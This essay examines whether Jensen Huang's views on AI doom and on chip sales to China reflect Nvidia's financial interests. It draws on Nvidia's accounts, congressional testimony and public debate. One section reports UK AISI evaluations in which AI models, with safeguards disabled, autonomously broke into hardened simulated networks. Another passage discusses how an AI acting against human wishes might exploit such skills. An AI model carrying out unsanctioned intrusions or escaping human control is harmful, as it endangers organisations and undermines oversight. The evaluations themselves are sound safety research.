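# The charge that Jensen Huang's views on AI risk and China serve Nvidia's business

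## What Huang argues and what Nvidia stands to gain

Jensen Huang co-founded the American chip company Nvidia in 1993 and is its chief executive. Nvidia designs AI chips, which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of such calculations, and technology companies buy thousands of the chips for their data centres. In the three months to October 25, 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, and its net profit was $65.3 billion. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on November 12, and the board reinstated him eleven days later (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia's Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*). In early December, members of Congress questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China, and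 about his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives.

Critics say that two of Huang's public positions are self-interested. He dismisses AI doom, the view that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, as science fiction, and he thinks the people who spread it, whom he calls "doomers", do harm. He also argues that keeping US chips out of China strengthens Chinese chipmakers, above all Huawei. On December 1, 2026, he told two House committees that the policy could give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

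Huang does not ask for unlimited sales. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee two days later, he argued that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He added that the government sets the policy and Nvidia's job is to comply.

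### Export controls and the chips for China

Export controls are US rules that forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries or require a government licence for it. The US first imposed broad controls on chip sales to China in October 2022 and has closed loopholes since (Lim, 2025, *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang warns of a 'tremendous loss'*). Officials can grant a licence, refuse it, attach conditions or leave the application undecided, so a licence requirement can work as an unannounced ban.

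The controls on chips turn largely on technical performance, so a chipmaker can design a product that falls just under the line. Nvidia did this with the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that is weaker than the company's Blackwell generation. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20 as well. The H200 is a stronger chip, but it too belongs to the generation before Blackwell, and in 2026 Nvidia began shipping Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin. A Chinese company that buys an H200 today gets hardware two generations behind the best that an American company can buy. (Washington later reopened some sales of these chips, and by mid-2026 Nvidia was shipping H200s to Chinese customers under licence.)

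### The sums at stake

The licence requirement for the H20 left Nvidia with stock that it had made for China and could not easily sell elsewhere. The company first expected a charge of $5.5 billion, meaning a write-off against its profits, but booked $4.5 billion. It also lost $2.5 billion of H20 sales in one quarter, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts*. Nvidia put the lost revenue for the first half of its financial year at $10.5 billion, Sternlicht (2025) reported in *Nvidia's CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion*. That total includes the $2.5 billion, which leaves about $8 billion for the following quarter. Adding the charge to the lost sales would double-count some of the loss, because part of the charge is the cost of the chips that Nvidia could not sell.

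Huang's own estimate of the market is larger. In May 2025 he said that China would "probably" be a $50 billion market within two or three years. This is a forecast for all suppliers, and Huang was arguing for access to that market. He has also said, over time, that Nvidia's share of it fell from about 95% before the controls took hold to 50% by the spring of 2025, and then to zero. The last figure comes from a podcast remark that PC Gamer quoted in the title of its article *'In China we have now dropped to zero'*.

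The figures below indicate how much China has mattered to Nvidia as a whole. They come from the copy of Nvidia's annual report in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. Nvidia's financial years end in late January, and the percentages are calculated from the two columns before them.

| Financial year ending | Total revenue | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
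| January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |

Nvidia could report $19.7 billion in revenue from China in a year, despite Huang's statement that it has no share of the Chinese market, mostly because the two figures cover different things. Huang's zero refers to AI chips in China, while the table covers everything Nvidia sells, including graphics cards for gamers. Nvidia also assigns each sale to the country where the customer has its headquarters, so a Chinese company's order can count as Chinese revenue even when the hardware goes elsewhere. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) notes that the company adopted this method only in the third quarter of the last year in the table. Nvidia then restated the earlier years.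 For the year to January 2025, the new method gives $25.0 billion, while the data site Bullfincher still lists $17.1 billion, apparently on the old method.

For AI chips alone, zero is nearly right. H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89.0 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 26, 2026, or less than $0.9 billion. US controls were no longer the only obstacle, so lifting them would not by itself deliver the market Huang describes. Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s its licences covered, and it took a further charge of $0.4 billion on them. The chips also faced a 25% tariff when they passed through the United States.

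If it did, though, and Nvidia won half of a $50 billion market, the company would bring in another $25 billion a year. That is nearly 12% of the $215.9 billion it made in revenue in its last full financial year. Nvidia has grown so fast since then that the same sum is only 7% of its revenue over the last four quarters, which was about $362 billion. At the October pace, Nvidia sells that much in under three weeks. Few companies would dismiss $25 billion, but Nvidia doesn't need it, and Huang has told investors not to count on it. The company has left the Chinese market out of its forecasts since June 2025, and its $130 billion outlook for the current quarter excludes any sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

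### Whether Nvidia could gain from China now

If Nvidia already sells every AI chip it can get made, each chip it sells in China leaves one fewer to sell elsewhere. Nvidia would gain only the difference in price, and the $25 billion in the example would mostly replace other sales. So how much Nvidia now stands to gain from selling to China depends on whether demand or supply limits its sales.

The public evidence suggests that Nvidia's sales are limited more by supply than by demand. Nvidia pays other companies to manufacture its chips, and Fortune (2026) reported in February that its commitments to suppliers had risen from $50.3 billion. By November they had reached $390 billion, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A company does not commit to that much capacity if it has trouble finding buyers. Nvidia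 also doubled its revenue in a year with almost no AI chip sales in China. It kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs, so it is unlikely to have been cutting prices to sell its stock.

None of this quite proves that Nvidia sells all it can make. Large commitments show what the company expects to sell later, and those expectations could be too optimistic. A count of orders it could not fill would be better evidence. In February 2026, Huang said supply would be "very tight" for a couple of quarters, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, but he seems to have been talking about chips for gamers. The two write-offs suggest otherwise. Both were losses on chips already built for China, which Nvidia could not sell as planned once the border was closed to them, even during a boom. The first covered billions of dollars' worth of H20s, and the second a smaller amount of H200s.

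New sales to China would probably add to Nvidia's revenue now, though much less than $25 billion, and the company's larger interest is probably long-term. Programmers mostly use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's own software. Code written for CUDA does not run on a Huawei chip without rework, so developers who have built on Nvidia have a reason to buy Nvidia again. If Chinese developers are cut off from Nvidia's chips, they have to learn Huawei's tools. Their work improves those tools, the sales fund better chips, and in time Huawei can offer both the chips and the software to customers in other countries. Nvidia would then have to defend its business outside China, which came to $196 billion in the last full financial year.

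Huang makes much the same argument as an investor would, but about America instead of Nvidia. In May 2025 he praised President Trump for seeing that the United States must "get the world to build on the American stack instead of alternatives". Because that stack is largely Nvidia's, the commercial and patriotic versions of his argument lead to the same prediction on this point and are very hard to tell apart. Investors took the loss of near-term Chinese sales calmly. Nvidia's shares rose about 5% in after-hours trading on the day it disclosed the $10.5 billion.

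Nvidia probably has even more money at stake in the debate over AI doom, although the sum is harder to estimate. Data centres brought in 93% of its revenue in the latest quarter, and its customers build them to train and run larger and larger AI systems. If fear of catastrophe led governments to slow that work, Nvidia would lose sales in all its markets at once. A 10% fall in data-centre sales would cost it about $43 billion a year at the present rate, far more than the $25 billion in the Chinese example. Nvidia's accounts suggest that Huang's dismissal of AI doom deserves at least as much suspicion as his views on China, though discussions of his motives tend to focus on China, where lawmakers have particular sales to ask about.

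### Three things the charge can mean

People who call Huang's views commercially motivated may have quite different accusations in mind, and it takes different evidence to support them.

The harshest version of the charge is that Huang does not believe what he says. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, came close to this when she said that he had "repeatedly lied to the American people" to justify his sales to China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Good evidence for this would be private messages or internal documents in which Huang contradicts his public statements. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records, so such evidence may still turn up. So far the closest evidence is a change in how Huang answers questions. CBS News' *Huang's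 testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that he used to say with confidence that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, but in nearly 12 hours of testimony on December 1 he mostly answered that he did not know or did not recall. That is damaging, but he might have given the same answers if he had spoken carelessly before and was now following legal advice. The change also concerns what he knew about smuggling, not whether he believes that export controls help Huawei or that AI doom is science fiction. Even if documents showed that he was insincere about either claim, the claim itself could still be true.

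A milder accusation is that Huang is sincere but holds his views because they benefit Nvidia. This is a common failing that no document is likely to reveal, so one would have to look at the pattern of his opinions: whether they shift when Nvidia's interests shift, and whether he ever holds one that costs the company money. The pattern so far is suggestive. He attacked the H20 restriction, which hurt Nvidia, and on the same call welcomed the end of the AI diffusion rule, a Biden administration measure that sorted countries into three tiers of access to AI chips and would have limited Nvidia's sales abroad. His principle that America should get the best chips first is a concession, but it costs Nvidia little while American customers are buying them so fast. He has also kept up his argument about China while China's share of Nvidia's revenue has halved. That is weak evidence against the idea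 that his opinions follow this year's sales, and hardly any against the idea that they follow Nvidia's long-run position. Even if the accusation is right, it would only explain how Huang came to his opinion, and judging that opinion would still require finding out how export controls affect Huawei.

Huang gains or loses depending on what his audience believes, and this conflict of interest makes his word weak evidence whether or not he is honest. In an example with invented numbers, a listener thinks export controls are equally likely to work or backfire. An expert with no stake then says they backfire. If experts like her say so 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the listener should now be 80% confident that they backfire. If the speaker is instead a chip executive who would say so 95% of the time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false, the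 listener's confidence should rise only from 50% to about 51%.

This last version rests only on Nvidia's financial stake, which the company's own accounts establish. It needs no other documents and no guesses about Huang's psychology. It is also the most limited of the three, because it gives a reason to ignore Huang's word but no reason to believe the opposite. It doesn't weaken any facts or arguments he offers that other people can check. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that does not sell chips, supported one premise of his case, that China is not far behind in AI. His opponents' word has to be discounted for self-interest too. Dario Amodei, who says that the United States should not sell powerful chips to China, runs Anthropic, an AI developer with Chinese competitors that would like to buy them.

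## The dispute over his dismissal of AI doom

In June 2025, soon after Amodei said AI could wipe out about half of entry-level office jobs within five years, Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei said. In 2026 he argued against warnings about AI again, to podcast listeners, investors and officials, and was blunter about why he thinks people give them.

### What he said in 2026

In January Huang told the technology podcast *No Priors* that "very well-respected people" had "done a lot of damage" with stories about the end of the world. He argued that fear keeps people from making the investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He was fairly careful at this stage, and TechSpot quotes him as saying that it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists entirely. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* also reports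 something like an argument against AI doom itself. Huang said no company was anywhere near building a "God AI" that understands everything from human language to proteins and physics, though one might come on a "biblical" or "galactic" timescale. This helps his case only if AI has to master everything before it becomes dangerous, and people who fear AI doom need not assume that. A system that was very good at hacking or designing weapons might be enough.

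In an interview reported in May, Huang called it "ridiculous" to scare people into believing that AI threatens humanity's existence, democracy or half of entry-level jobs. He suggested that the chief executives who say such things had developed a "God complex". Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, adds that Huang thought guard rails were worth arguing for and believed that those who warn of an apocalypse mean to help.

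In a July interview for Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, Huang called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" and "science fiction". He said policymakers should consult more than "one or two" chief executives and should not restrict AI because of scenarios that have not materialised. He was speaking at the opening of a new phase of a Texas factory that makes AI systems for Nvidia (Axios, 2026).

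At a Goldman Sachs conference in September, Huang said people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* presents this as a dismissal of recent AI fears in general, but the quoted remarks are about cybersecurity, and a person could agree with them and still fear that AI could cause human extinction.

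On December 2, the day after his House testimony, Huang acknowledged at Nvidia's conference in Washington that the danger of harm from technology was real and called for steps to "enhance safety", according to Gooding (2026), in *What Jensen Huang told Nvidia event after 12-hour testimony to congress*. He wanted developers to give AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as few permissions as possible, to monitor them continuously and to have teams of attackers and defenders test them before release. He had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that it would be "kind of insane" to let an agent run with nobody watching it. He therefore seems not to have retreated under pressure from Congress, but to have believed all year that AI can do ordinary harm and that talk of extinction is nonsense. EconoTimes' *Jensen Huang Calls for Stronger AI-Agent Safeguards at GTC Washington,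 D.C* (2026) also reports that he used the session to present an Nvidia system for managing agents, which by his own reasoning in September would be grounds for suspecting his warning.

Much of Huang's evidence for his view concerns jobs. He often uses the example of radiology. People once warned students away from it because they expected AI to replace radiologists, and now there is a shortage. In May he cited growing demand for software engineers. The failed forecast about radiologists is a decent reason to doubt later forecasts about employment, but it has almost no bearing on whether people could lose control of an AI system. Huang uses "doomer" for both worries, so a good argument against the worry about jobs can sound like an answer to the worry about control.

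### Whether he is biased or only wrong

The case against Huang, as Axios puts it, is that he can sell more chips the more AI grows and the fewer restrictions governments place on it. Critics can strengthen this case without accusing him of lying, because the rules sought by people worried about extinction, such as limits on the largest training runs, would mean fewer or smaller data centres to fill with Nvidia's chips. "Doomer messages causes policy," Huang himself said in January, adding that the policy may affect the industry, as Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* reports. He also tells his listeners to ask what people who warn of catastrophe hope to gain. His critics can ask the same about him, and Nvidia's accounts show what he has to gain. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* finds it hard not to see an ulterior motive, "padding his bottom line".

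But some fear of AI is good for the chip business. Gizmodo also points out that companies use talk of enormous risks as marketing, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. And a developer that expects to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, has good reason to buy a lot of chips. So Nvidia benefits most if people believe that AI will be immensely powerful but governments don't restrict it. This is fairly consistent with Huang's remarks in January, when he objected in particular to people who take their fears to governments.

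Safety writers who accuse Huang of self-interest have tended to do so over China. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* is the fullest example. In it Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and its dangers, goes through Huang's April interview with Patel almost line by line. He is scathing about Huang on chip sales, and says Nvidia's hardware sales are all that Huang cares about. But he thinks Huang's doubts about superintelligence are sincere. He calls Huang "legitimately unpilled", slang for sincerely unconvinced, and says he doesn't understand what his company is helping to create. The critics Mowshowitz quotes also focus on China. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, for instance, says that a man who "wrote off billions" will of course oppose export controls. None of them accuses Huang of denying AI doom for money, an accusation that comes mostly from journalists.

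The people who know the most about AI doom have mostly told Huang that he is wrong, not that he is biased, perhaps because the error seems more urgent to someone who believes that AI could kill everyone. This makes the charge of bias harder to support with expert opinion on AI doom than on China, even though Nvidia has more money at stake over AI doom.

Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios in September that "you can't ignore" that Huang is "talking his own book", an investors' phrase for promoting what one already owns. But Gordon did not think Huang's story was merely self-serving, because he considers Huang "genuinely a techno-optimist". He thought Huang would be more believable if he spent more time on the fears themselves and explained why people should be less afraid. That seems right, and because the advice is about Huang's arguments, it would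 apply equally if Nvidia had nothing to gain.

Gordon was giving an impression of Huang's character. A mistake that Huang described to Patel is better evidence that he is sincere. Anthropic needed money in its early years, and Nvidia did not invest, partly because it had less cash then and partly because Huang did not grasp how much computing power the company would need. Google and Amazon did invest, and Anthropic built its models largely on their chips instead of Nvidia's. If Huang had privately believed the AI labs' predictions and only scoffed in public, he would have had a strong reason to find the money. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who favours rapid development, also took the story as an admission that Huang had not believed in what was coming. Huang's scepticism therefore cost Nvidia business, which is evidence that it was honest. But this doesn't settle much about his dismissal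 of AI doom, because the mistake was about how large AI would become, he made it years ago, and he says that he has learned from it.

### His counter-charge against the AI labs

Huang answers his critics by saying that the executives who warn of catastrophe are self-interested too. On a podcast in January, he said that no company should ask governments for more AI regulation. He called the intentions of those who do "deeply conflicted", because they are chief executives "advocating for themselves", and asked why they were talking to governments about "regulations to suffocate startups". This is an accusation of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the regulations that cover them to their own advantage. But when one of the podcast's hosts asked whether he meant regulatory capture, Huang said he didn't know. In July he was more definite, telling Axios that some companies hope for regulations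 "to their advantage".

He did not name the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are the obvious candidates, since both have pressed Washington to take the risks of the most advanced systems seriously, and Axios reports that other critics also think these campaigns could entrench the two companies. Regulation can favor large companies because safety tests, audits and legal staff cost them a small part of their revenue but may cost a new company more than it has. How much a particular rule would hurt startups depends on whom it covers. A rule for the few developers that train the largest models would not apply to most startups, while requiring a licence to release any model could put many of them out of business.

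Amodei and Anthropic answered an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, after Huang said that Amodei thought AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. The company replied that Amodei had never claimed this and had called for a national transparency standard for all AI developers, including Anthropic. On the *Big Technology* podcast that summer, Amodei called Huang's description an outrageous lie. The reply refutes the claim that Amodei wants a monopoly, but it is a weaker answer to the suspicion of regulatory capture, since a rule that binds Anthropic can still suit it better than its smaller rivals.

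The larger weakness in Huang's counter-charge is that it applies to only some of the people who warn of AI doom. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, is a university professor. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, the same week as Huang's Goldman Sachs appearance, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Mowshowitz owns Nvidia shares but argues for a policy that would restrict Nvidia's sales. Any of them could be wrong about AI, but none of them is trying to protect an AI company from startups.

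Nvidia's own position complicates the accusation further. It is a major partner and supplier to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so Huang is criticising his own customers, which he might avoid if he thought only of next quarter's sales. If regulation did entrench those two companies, Nvidia would still sell to them. But Nvidia has a reason to want many AI developers instead of a few. Large developers can bargain over prices or turn to other chips, as Anthropic has done with Google's and Amazon's, and startups usually can't. Protecting startups from regulation would therefore suit Nvidia, though Huang may also sincerely want to protect them.

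### The cybersecurity claim and the British test

Huang's September remark is easier to check than his views on extinction. If the cybersecurity industry created the problem to sell products, a body that sells nothing should find little to worry about. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had already published a worrying result when he spoke. In April 2026, it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could take over a small simulated company network from start to finish, a task it estimated would take human experts 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and was the first to complete the task.

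That network was weakly defended. AISI then spent five months building a much harder one, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). A typical successful run by the newer model cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

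*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the models for attacks. The network was small, had automatic protection but no human defenders, and lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A mistake in its setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't show how often the models would succeed against a real company whose security staff were watching.

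Huang could also point out that AISI built the network with help from SpecterOps, a security company that might gain from a frightening result. But an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed at every attempt, so not every recent model could pass the test, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. AISI also said that the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, a rating that might look like the sort of advertising Huang complained about if it came from OpenAI alone. OpenAI uses that label for models that can, among other things, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

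The British results are strong evidence that the threat is real, and they contradict Huang's suggestion that the security industry created it to sell products. He may still be right that security companies time their warnings to suit their product launches, but they could do that with a real threat too.

The results are much weaker evidence about extinction. An AI system that acted against human wishes would probably find it useful to break into computers, so the test measured a skill that matters in many accounts of AI doom. But the models were following the testers' instructions. The test didn't show whether a future system would attack people on its own initiative, or whether it could get from capturing a network to killing everyone. The pace of improvement is more awkward for Huang, because AI went from sometimes beating a weak network to reliably beating a hardened one in eight months.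 In July he advised Washington not to restrict AI over scenarios that have not materialised. Governments can follow that advice on cyberattacks and respond after the first serious damage, though waiting would allow some harm. They couldn't respond after extinction, so Huang would need to argue that it is too unlikely to plan for, rather than just call it "science fiction".

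## The dispute over selling chips to China

Huang's argument for selling chips to China is easier to test than his views on extinction from AI, because much of it is a forecast about one company, Huawei, and some of the results are already known.

### The forecast about Huawei

In his written statement to two House committees on December 1, Huang argued that if the US government kept American suppliers out of China, Huawei would have a protected market in which to build up its scale, technology and technical standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he wrote, as EconoTimes reports, referring to the mobile-network technology in which Huawei leads the world. The comparison is loose, because America's main makers of mobile-network equipment had merged with or sold out to European rivals by 2011, before 5G existed, and for reasons other than a ban on sales to China.

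Huang had made the argument more fully in his April interview with Patel. China has plenty of energy, engineers and factories, he said, so it will build AI with or without American chips. By his count, half the world's AI developers are in China, and if they can't buy from Nvidia they will write their software for Huawei's chips. China also publishes more open models, which anyone can download and run, than any other country. Chinese labs would tune those models to run best on Huawei's chips, so customers in India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia would buy those chips. America would lose the Chinese market and, with it, much of its influence over how the rest of the world builds AI.

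Huang concludes that chip sales to China should continue within national-security limits. "Within those boundaries, I believe America is stronger when U.S. companies compete," he told the House committees, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He says American buyers should get the newest chips first, but is otherwise vague about the limits. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales* quotes him telling reporters a year earlier that America should "offer the most competitive chips we can to the Chinese market", which suggests he wants the limits to be fairly wide.

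The weakest step in the argument is from a protected home market to success abroad. Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and Chinese rivals flourished anyway. Huang replied that people can switch car brands from one day to the next, but programmers rarely abandon a computing system they have built on. Earlier in the interview, Patel had objected that Anthropic already runs its models on several companies' chips. Huang said that this takes a lot of work, and that customers in poorer countries will want something that works "out of the box". He is probably right that small customers are less flexible than Anthropic. But if switching is as hard as he says, Chinese labs are now struggling to switch to Huawei, which is what supporters of export controls want.

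### Huang's answers under pressure

Patel said he was undecided about chip sales and would play devil's advocate. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview and was withholding it from the public while companies fixed the security flaws it had found. Patel argued that American labs had built such a model first because they had more computing power, and that their lead gave defenders time to prepare. With more chips, he said, a Chinese lab could build one sooner and pose a greater danger by running a million copies as hackers rather than a thousand.

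Huang said that China already had all the computing power it needed for this. When Patel asked him to acknowledge that extra chips could at least potentially do harm, he pointed instead to the potential harm of losing the Chinese market. He had come closer to admitting it a little earlier, when he said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He thinks that America gains more than it loses, which may be true, but he never said how much it would lose.

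Patel also saw a conflict between two of Huang's claims: that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips are better, and that China would do the same things without them. Huang thought the claims were obviously compatible, since people who can't get the better product take the only one available. That explains why Chinese companies would buy Huawei's chips if they couldn't get Nvidia's, but it doesn't show that they could build equally good models with them, because a lab with better chips can train a better model. Huang answered that Nvidia's chips are better because they are easier to program, but that would also help a lab get more done, since its programmers would waste less time.

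Patel did not accuse Huang of arguing for money, but Huang suspected that the other side's policy served someone's interests. He asked why Patel wanted one layer of the AI industry to lose a market so that another could benefit, and later said that giving up China would harm national security "all for the benefit of one company". He did not name the company, but they had been discussing Anthropic's model. He reminded Patel that Nvidia is American, and asked him to accept that any extra sale by the American technology industry is beneficial. That assumption may explain how Huang could sincerely see no conflict of interest, because if everything Nvidia sells helps America, Nvidia's interest and the country's are the same. But his critics' case is that some sales help Nvidia and hurt America, so he can't simply assume otherwise.

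Some listeners attributed Huang's answers to financial interest. Miessler (2026), in *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, accepted his argument for keeping other countries reliant on American technology, but thought Huang kept repeating himself because "his paycheck depends on not hearing the other side". Mowshowitz called him an unreliable narrator. Both inferred a motive from bad answers, which sincere people also give.

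### Computing power and the Chinese military

Huang's most criticized claim is that China has already passed the threshold of computing power it needs. *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, replies that more computing power is always useful. Researchers need it even to invent the better algorithms that Huang expects to make up for a shortage of chips. Patel said that the founders of Chinese AI companies complain of being short of computing power. Their complaints are fairly credible because they can only encourage Washington to keep its controls. Smith (2026) also concludes in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* that the controls are holding back Chinese AI.

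ChinaTalk is less worried than Patel about hacking. It expects defenders to adapt quickly to AI attacks, for instance by disconnecting important networks from the internet, so the first country to get a model capable of them would not keep its advantage for long. But it calls Huang "willfully naïve" for proposing to deal with the danger by talking to China. President Obama reached an understanding with Xi Jinping about cyberattacks, but ChinaTalk says it lasted perhaps three months. Americans have since found Chinese hackers inside their power grids, water utilities, ports and pipelines.

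Huang has also said that China doesn't need Nvidia's chips to build its military. ChinaTalk responds that Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, can find the Chinese army's purchase orders for Nvidia hardware with a web search. The orders show that the Chinese military sees some use for the hardware, but they don't quite refute Huang, because an army can want something it doesn't strictly need. They also don't show how much of the hardware the army received or how much difference it made.

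On December 1 Huang testified that he was not aware of the Chinese military using Nvidia's chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary from the committee's Republican majority, reports that he repeatedly said he was unfamiliar with the military uses of his technology and would defer to the government on them. This answer is honourable, but it weakens his claim to Patel in April that leaving the Chinese market was "a disservice to our national security", because someone who leaves the military questions to others is poorly placed to judge that.

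### Whether Huawei could make more chips

Much of the dispute depends on whether Chinese chipmakers could produce more if they had more customers. If they have idle factories, as Huang says, then each chip Nvidia sells in China takes a sale from Huawei and adds little to China's computing power. If they already make all they can, Nvidia's chips add to the country's supply, and Huawei still sells everything it produces. Selling to China would then do the harm that critics fear and bring very little of the benefit that Huang promises, at least until Chinese production catches up.

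The evidence from 2026 favours the critics. *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power this year as Nvidia. If Nvidia sold 4% of its output in China, it would supply more computing power than Huawei makes in total. With a protected market, a supportive government and idle factories, Huawei would surely be making more than that. The estimate does not cover other Chinese chipmakers or the chips that China already has, so the country as a whole is not 25 times behind.

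Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. Even if that is true, those chips provide less computing power than the number suggests, because Patel put Huawei's 910C at between a third and a half as powerful as an H200. In the same conversation, Huang called China's computing power "enormous" and said that America had 100 times more than anywhere else. If America's lead is even roughly that large, Chinese labs could use a lot more computing power. ChinaTalk judged that Huang stretched the truth most about China's capacity to make chips.

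Huang's forecast looks better over the longer term. In September Guo Ping, the chairman of Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that the company's goal in computing was to become Nvidia. Zhou (2026), in *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia*, adds that Guo wants every large model in the world to run efficiently on Huawei's chips and thinks that rapid change in AI may wear down the advantage of Nvidia's CUDA software. Huang describes this same route into foreign markets.

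Huang had also warned Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome" if a model from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, came out on Huawei's chips first. In December DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The chips were running a finished model for users, which is easier than training a new one, but DeepSeek has evidently done much of the work of moving from Nvidia's software to Huawei's. It is unclear whether foreign customers will follow, and Huawei can hardly supply many of them while it makes so few chips.

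Huawei's leaders seem to agree with Huang. Its chairman thanked the American government for enabling China's chip industry to grow (Udinmwen, 2026, *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*). In November the company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, asked The New York Times to pass on his thanks to Trump. These statements are weak evidence, because executives under sanctions like to say that the sanctions have failed, and a company that really benefited from them would have some reason to keep quiet.

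Beijing's behaviour is more informative. Mueller's *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* points out that the Chinese government discourages its companies from buying Nvidia's chips and in 2024 launched a $47 billion state fund for chipmaking. Officials who turn away better chips presumably believe, as Huang does, that competition from Nvidia would hold Huawei back. But they can also protect Huawei's market whatever Washington decides, and in 2026 they kept Nvidia from selling all the H200s it had licences for. The 2024 fund is the third of its kind, and the first dates from 2014, eight years before the broad American controls, so China's drive for self-sufficiency did not begin as a reaction to them. The controls have probably sped up an effort that China would have made anyway.

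The United States could also restrain Huawei without selling chips to China, by tightening export limits on chipmaking tools. A protected market is worth much less to Huawei if it can't make enough chips to supply it. ChinaTalk says Chinese factories could not maintain even their current chip output without foreign tools, and criticizes the administration for doing almost nothing to close the gaps in the limits. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would apply the limits to all of China instead of particular companies, restrict repairs to machines already there, and press allies to do the same.

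Huang could show that he worries about Huawei for America's sake by supporting tighter limits on chipmaking tools, which would hurt Huawei without directly costing Nvidia anything, though Beijing might retaliate. But when Patel brought up the existing limits on chipmaking technology, Huang answered only that America sells China a lot of memory chips and processors and is right to do so.

### His statements about smuggling

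In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 1, 2026, he told the House committees under oath that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says members asked him many times whether he stood by his earlier remark, and that he pointed to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures instead. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

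When Warren challenged Huang about the earlier denials, he replied, "It was not a lie," and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. But his 2025 remark was about all diversion, and this defence covers only one customer. He also testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after getting the impression that the company did not want Nvidia to look inside some boxes. Nobody has yet established that Megaspeed diverted chips, but that impression was a reason to be less sure that it had not.

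Huang told the Senate that Nvidia has never knowingly supplied restricted chips to a buyer who was passing them on to China or planned to. This could be true even if many chips have reached China, because it depends on what Nvidia believed, and a company can more easily make that claim if it investigates its customers less.

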